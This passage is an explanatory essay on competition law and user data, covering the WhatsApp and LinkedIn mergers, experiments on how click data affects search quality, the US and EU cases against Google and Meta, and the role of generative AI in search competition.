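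Other authorities did act on the data sharing. Hamburg's data protection commissioner ordered it to stop in September 2016. Italy's competition authority fined WhatsApp €3 million under consumer law for forcing users to accept the new terms, according to Mondaq's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information in WhatsApp review*. The EU's data protection authorities, writing jointly as WP29 (2017), told WhatsApp that the consent it relied on was deficient. INSEAD (2022) reports that WhatsApp has shared data such as phone numbers with Facebook since 2016, except in the EU.

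In January 2021 WhatsApp announced another change of terms, and people downloaded Telegram nearly 11.9 million times in a week. In November 2024 the Competition Commission of India ruled that the new terms were an abuse of dominance. It fined Meta (formerly Facebook) 2.13 billion rupees (about $25 million) and barred WhatsApp for five years from sharing user data with other Meta companies for advertising. An appeal tribunal lifted the ban a year later but upheld the fine.

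So the Commission had relied too much on the threat that users would leave. Stucke and Grunes were right to doubt that competition from small, privacy-focused apps could protect users of a large one. But as Esayas acknowledges, this does not show that the merger caused the change of terms. An independent WhatsApp would also have needed revenue, and might have turned to advertising. The merger also did not end all improvement in privacy, since in 2016 Facebook copied WhatsApp by adding a limited form of end-to-end encryption to Messenger.

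The Commission's view of WhatsApp's market has also changed. In 2014 it expected users to switch apps easily. In the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), which concerns access for competing AI assistants, it found that Meta had "at first sight" been dominant in European communication apps since at least January 2023. Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants* notes that the Commission based this finding on WhatsApp's many users and on network effects that make switching hard. But the Commission normally looks only two or three years ahead when it reviews a merger, so dominance in 2023 does not prove that its forecast for 2017 was wrong. The network effects it cited are also traditional rather than data-driven.

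### How the authorities have changed

The Commission took privacy more seriously in 2016, when Microsoft bought LinkedIn. It found that privacy was an important parameter of competition between professional social networks, particularly in countries such as Germany. Microsoft could have used Windows and Office to bring LinkedIn more members until the market tipped in LinkedIn's favour, driving out smaller networks, including any that offered more privacy. Microsoft therefore promised to let computer makers leave LinkedIn off Windows and to keep Office working with competing networks.

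The Commission was less worried about combining the two firms' data, because a "large amount" of user data useful to advertisers would remain available elsewhere. *Big Data and Merger Control in the EU* objects that the Commission never explained how it knew this amount was enough or whether the remaining data could replace what the merging firms held.

The EU Court of Justice gave privacy a firmer place in competition law in July 2023, in Meta v Bundeskartellamt. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had forbidden Facebook to combine users' Facebook data with their data from WhatsApp, Instagram and outside websites without their consent. The Court held that a competition authority may consider a breach of data protection law when deciding whether a dominant firm has abused its position, as long as it cooperates with the data protection authorities. It also held that users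 must be free to refuse such processing and still get an equivalent service, if necessary for an appropriate fee. This is close to Stucke and Grunes's condition that people need real alternatives before their choices can reveal what they want. The case concerned abuse of dominance and did not create a test for mergers.

Official guidance has also moved towards the book's position. The 2023 US merger guidelines let the agencies define a market by considering a "worsening of terms" other than price. The Commission's 2024 notice on market definition treats privacy protection as part of quality and mentions the SSNDQ test for products with no monetary price. Neither document provides a unit for measuring privacy.

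Stucke came to doubt that more competition would be enough. In *Breaking Away* (2022), he argues that when firms earn their money from targeted advertising, competition can push them to get better at tracking people and holding their attention. Splitting up a data-opoly might then leave several firms competing to do the same thing, so he wants stronger privacy rules alongside stronger antitrust. WhatsApp competed with Facebook on privacy in 2014, but it sold no adverts and charged some of its users a dollar a year.

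## What experiments and trials have found

A data-driven network effect occurs when more data makes a service noticeably better and the better service draws more users. Researchers have tested both steps most closely in web search, although search companies usually keep their click records secret.

### Whether more data improve the results

In *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) tested how much search results depend on data about past clicks, working with Cliqz, a small German search engine that stressed privacy. Comparing Google with a smaller search engine doesn't show this, because Google may also have a better algorithm. So one night in April 2020, Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and varied only how much of its click data the algorithm could use, from all of it down to 0.1 per cent. If users had clicked a link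 ten times after a certain query, the algorithm counted five clicks at the 50 per cent level and none at the 1 per cent level. Two research assistants and more than 500 paid online workers then rated the results for 493 queries on a seven-point scale, along with results from Google and Bing, without knowing which engine had produced which.

For common queries, Cliqz needed only about 20 per cent of its data to reach its best quality, and its results were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, its results were much worse than Google's and were still improving when the algorithm used all of Cliqz's data. Klein and colleagues can't say whether having Google's data would have allowed Cliqz to catch up.

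Cliqz had sorted a week of its German users' queries by how common they were:

| Queries | Average searches for each per week | Share of all searches |
|---|---|---|
| Most common 0.2% | 72.1 | 11% |
| Next 0.8% | 9.8 | 6% |
| Next 4% | 3.2 | 10% |
| Next 20% | 1.2 | 18% |
| Least common 75% | 1.0 | 56% |

Klein and colleagues count the bottom two groups as rare, and by that definition rare queries made up 74 per cent of searches. That figure depends on the size of the sample, because a query that only one Cliqz user typed in a week may have reached Google hundreds of times. In a 2017 study of several hundred billion searches on two large engines, He and colleagues describe popular queries as the majority of searches. The 74 per cent figure therefore describes a small engine's problem better than search as a whole.

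The rounding in the experiment may also exaggerate the effect for rare queries. A link with one recorded click loses that click at every level below 100 per cent, whereas an engine that really had half the data would keep about half of such links. Klein and colleagues consider their estimates conservative for other reasons. For example, Cliqz did not retrain its algorithm on the smaller data, and retraining would probably have made the search results even worse.

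Cliqz's browser and its Firefox extension anonymously recorded people's searches and clicks on any search engine, including Google. This supports Manne and Auer's argument that outsiders can collect much the same information as a dominant firm. But Cliqz had too few users to learn much about rare queries, and it announced its closure shortly after the experiment.

Schaefer and Sapi (2023) studied Yahoo's search records in *Complementarities in Learning from Data*. They found that the click-through rate (the share of searches in which a user clicks a given result) rose as Yahoo gathered more data, and rose faster when Yahoo could also track individual users. This is evidence that the scope of data matters, since a firm that knows more about each person learns more from the same number of searches. It is weaker evidence than the Cliqz experiment because nobody varied Yahoo's data on purpose,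 so other differences between queries may explain part of the result. A 2019 study of German searches found that Google often adapts its results to the user's region but rarely to the individual.

Lei, Chen and Sen ran an experiment with a smaller search engine in China that had been receiving data from the market leader. When they cut off this data for some users, clicks on the engine's search suggestions fell by 4.6 per cent.

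### Whether users respond to better results

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,354 American desktop computer users and recorded their searches with a browser extension. Some participants had to choose a search engine and got help setting it up. Only 1.2 per cent of Google users in this group chose Bing, which suggests that few of them were using Google just because switching was a nuisance.

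The researchers offered other Google users $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58 per cent switched. When those who had switched could choose again without payment, 33 per cent kept Bing. That is about 19 per cent of everyone who got the offer, compared with 1.2 per cent of people who had to choose without trying Bing. Two-thirds of those who kept Bing said it was better than they had expected. Many people apparently stay with Google because they underrate an alternative they have never used.

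Defaults also had a lasting effect. In another group, 81 per cent of Google users accepted $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and 46 per cent of those who accepted were still using it two months later. When the researchers asked why, 42 per cent of those still using Bing said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to.

To find out how much users care about quality, the researchers reversed the order of Bing's results for some participants. These people rated Bing lower, but its market share among them fell by only 3.4 percentage points. The estimate is imprecise and compatible with anything from no fall to a fall of 9 points. If the true effect is small, the second part of the feedback loop is weak, because an engine that improves its results will win few users.

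Weak demand for quality can itself give a firm market power. Allcott and colleagues cite a court's finding, based on Google's own experiments, that Google could make its results much worse without losing much revenue. Those experiments were in effect a test of a small but significant non-transitory decrease in quality (SSNDQ). The finding shows that Google had market power, but not that it came from data.

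Microsoft also gave the researchers search logs from Bing. They measured how the click-through rate on queries new to Bing rose as it collected more data. They estimate that access to Google's data would raise the click-through rate from 23.5 to 24.8 per cent, or about one extra click in every 77 searches. In their simulations, giving Bing these data hardly changes its market share, while removing switching costs, inattention and mistaken beliefs about quality raises its share from 11 to 24 per cent.

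Allcott and colleagues call the data estimate more speculative than their other findings because it rests on strong assumptions. They did not study phones, where switching may be harder, and their participants were richer and better educated than the average American adult. Three of the five authors used to work at Microsoft Research, and a fourth, Matthew Gentzkow, has done litigation consulting for Google and belonged to a Microsoft-funded research group. Google benefits from the conclusion that data sharing would do little, and Microsoft benefits from the conclusion that people underrate Bing.

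### How the two studies fit together

Klein and colleagues conclude that more competition requires making large search engines share data, though this probably isn't enough on its own. Allcott and colleagues expect data sharing to achieve very little. The studies' measurements are probably compatible, judging from how the studies were designed.

Cliqz was far smaller than Bing, the second-largest search engine in America. Allcott and colleagues found logarithmic returns to data, so each doubling of data adds the same amount to the click-through rate. If Google has 15 times as much data as Bing, in line with their shares of American queries, the gain of 1.3 points is about a third of a point per doubling. An engine of Cliqz's size would need many more doublings to match Google's data.

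The studies also measured different outcomes. Klein and colleagues asked people to rate search results, while Allcott and colleagues simulated market shares, which barely change if users pay little attention to quality. So more data could make a small search engine clearly better without attracting many users.

The Bing estimate also concerns unfamiliar queries, so the difference between the two studies is not simply that one measured rare queries and the other measured the average. Some unfamiliar queries, such as the name of someone suddenly in the news, soon become common, so they may resemble Cliqz's rare queries only at first.

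Neither study settles whether a newcomer needs Google's data. The Cliqz experiment shows that more data would have improved Cliqz's results, but not that an engine must have that data to compete. Allcott and colleagues' model includes only two search engines, Google and Bing, so it leaves out any firm that might enter the market if it had access to shared data.

### The case against Google

In October 2020 the US Justice Department and a group of states sued Google over its contracts with Apple, phone makers and mobile operators. Google paid these companies a share of its advertising revenue to make it the default search engine on their browsers and devices. The payments came to $26.3 billion in 2021. In his *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had used the contracts to maintain its monopoly illegally.

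According to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google*, Mehta found that the barriers protecting Google include capital costs, control of distribution, brand recognition and scale, by which he meant the volume of user data. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) gives his findings in more detail. It is one party's account, but it quotes the ruling at length. Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined. It trained one part of its ranking system on 13 months of user data, and Microsoft would have needed more than 17 years to collect as much. Mehta also found that even a little extra data can noticeably improve a small search engine, which fits the results from Cliqz.

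Mehta described a feedback loop much like the one in Stucke and Grunes's book. But Google broke the law through its contracts, which covered about half of American queries, not by having more data than anyone else. He accepted much the same argument about contracts and scale that FTC staff had made in their leaked 2012 report.

New search engines faced obstacles besides data. Neeva, founded by a former Google executive, built its own index of the web and could answer 60 per cent of queries itself. It closed within four years of launching its search engine, partly because it could not get good placement on browsers and phones.

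In September 2025 Mehta (2025) ordered Google to share data with "qualified competitors", meaning firms that meet privacy and security standards and plan to compete in search. He reasoned that merely ending the exclusive contracts would leave Google with an advantage it had partly gained by breaking the law. Google must provide:

- a single snapshot of certain data from its index of the web, to help competitors build their own
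- certain data on what users search for and click
- search results and text adverts for five years, with a limit on results of 40 per cent of a competitor's queries in the first year and less each year after that.

Mehta narrowed the data sharing to protect both Google's and its competitors' incentives to innovate, which Hagiu and Wright had warned that forced sharing could weaken. The Knight-Georgetown Institute objects that a single snapshot soon goes out of date, and that competitors can't compare it with a later one to learn how often Google revisits a page.

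Mehta declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser or stop paying to be the default search engine. He acknowledged that distributors would have reason to stay with Google because it can pay more, but feared that banning these payments would harm them. The *Brief of Economists and Legal & Technology Scholars as Amici Curiae* (2026) argues that data will not help a competitor that can't reach users, and that a monopolist can always outbid an entrant because it has more profit to protect. It proposes letting Google pay for default placement on only some devices.

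Allcott and colleagues' results support the emphasis on exposure but also show that it can harm users. In their model, making Bing the default on every browser would raise its share by 39 percentage points but cost each user the equivalent of $73 a year, because many strongly prefer Google. If browsers started with Bing and asked users to choose later, Google's share would fall by 15 points and users would be about as well off as before.

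Google appealed in January 2026 and, according to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss*, wants the whole judgment overturned. The Justice Department is appealing against the refusal to ban payments, but has accepted the decision on Chrome. One dispute is whether Mehta should have worked out how much of Google's data came from its illegal conduct before ordering the company to share data. The Justice Department argues that courts don't have to do this and are not well placed to do it.

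The appeal was still undecided in early December 2026. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides had asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December. Stucke is one of more than 40 professors who signed a brief in the case. Manne and Auer signed another, and Allcott and Gentzkow filed their own. Google and the authorities are also arguing in the lower court about how to carry out the order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

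### Europe's duty to share search data

The EU required Google to share search data without waiting for a court to find that Google had broken the law. Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law on the largest platforms, entitles competing search engines to request data on users' queries, clicks and views. Google must provide the data on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, after anonymising any personal data.

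Data on rare queries would help small engines most, but they are also the hardest to anonymise, because a query that only one person has ever made may contain that person's name and illness. DuckDuckGo complained in 2024 that Google's anonymised dataset left out about 99 per cent of queries. If that is right, competitors were getting data mainly on common queries, for which Cliqz already matched Google. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify what Google must do to comply, including whether companies that offer AI chatbots may ask for the data.

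### The case against Meta

The FTC sued Meta in December 2020 to undo its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025, because the FTC had not proved that Meta still had monopoly power. The FTC had defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends and family, which left out TikTok and YouTube. Boasberg included both. He found that posts from friends accounted for only 17 per cent of the time Americans spent on Facebook and 7 per cent of the time they spent on Instagram.

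He relied partly on an experiment in which an economist working for Meta paid people to use its apps less and recorded what they used instead. The International Center for Law & Economics quotes the court as calling one expert's field experiment "the single best evidence" on a central question of market definition. Such an experiment gets round the problem that a 5 per cent increase in a price of zero is still zero. Someone who will lose a payment by opening Facebook faces a price for using it, so an analyst can see which apps people switch to.

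The FTC also argued that Meta showed its power by making its apps worse, with more adverts and weaker privacy. Boasberg was not persuaded that the apps had become worse overall. A court that treats privacy as one part of quality has to weigh it against other changes, and many users liked the new videos. The judgment concerned Meta's power at the time of the trial, so it does not show whether buying WhatsApp in 2014 harmed competition. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

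### Generative AI

Manne and Auer (2024), in *From Data Myths to Data Reality*, argue that the rise of generative AI is evidence that incumbents' data matter little. If data were decisive, they say, Google, Meta and Amazon should have led the field, but OpenAI, a much younger company with far less user data, launched the most popular chatbot.

OpenAI's success is strong evidence against the idea that the firm with the most data always wins, though Stucke and Grunes did not hold that view. It is weaker evidence about search. Developers train chatbots largely on text, much of it from the public web, so they had less need for records of which links people click. OpenAI's success shows that a company can build a new kind of product without such records, but it doesn't show whether a company could build a good search engine without them.

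Chatbots also need a search engine to answer questions about recent events. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, testified in April 2025 that OpenAI had asked Google for access to its search technology and that Google had refused. OpenAI's request is close to the licensing question that Stucke and Grunes wanted to ask companies, and Google's refusal likewise shows only that the access had some value.

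Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI and built ChatGPT into its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. Klein and colleagues point out that Google's worldwide share of about 90 per cent had hardly changed by September 2024, and suggest that even a huge investment in a better algorithm can't make up for a lack of data. Another explanation, from the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, is that people who never try Bing don't find out that it has improved.

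Search engine market shares also exclude questions that people now ask chatbots instead. Eddy Cue, a senior Apple executive, testified in May 2025 that searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time, which he attributed to AI. Google responded that its total queries were still growing.

Mehta called generative AI a potential threat to Google's dominance and made AI companies eligible to receive Google's data. He let Google keep paying for default placement partly because he thought these companies were better funded to compete than older search engines were. Stucke and Grunes had doubted that investors would fund a challenger in search, and Mehta found in 2024 that venture capitalists were avoiding the field, so AI has changed at least that part of the problem. The *Brief of Economists and Legal & Technology Scholars as Amici Curiae* objects that AI companies still need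 to reach people through browsers and phones, where Google can pay to promote its own chatbot, Gemini. Mehta has said he would reconsider a ban on payments if his order does not substantially restore competition.
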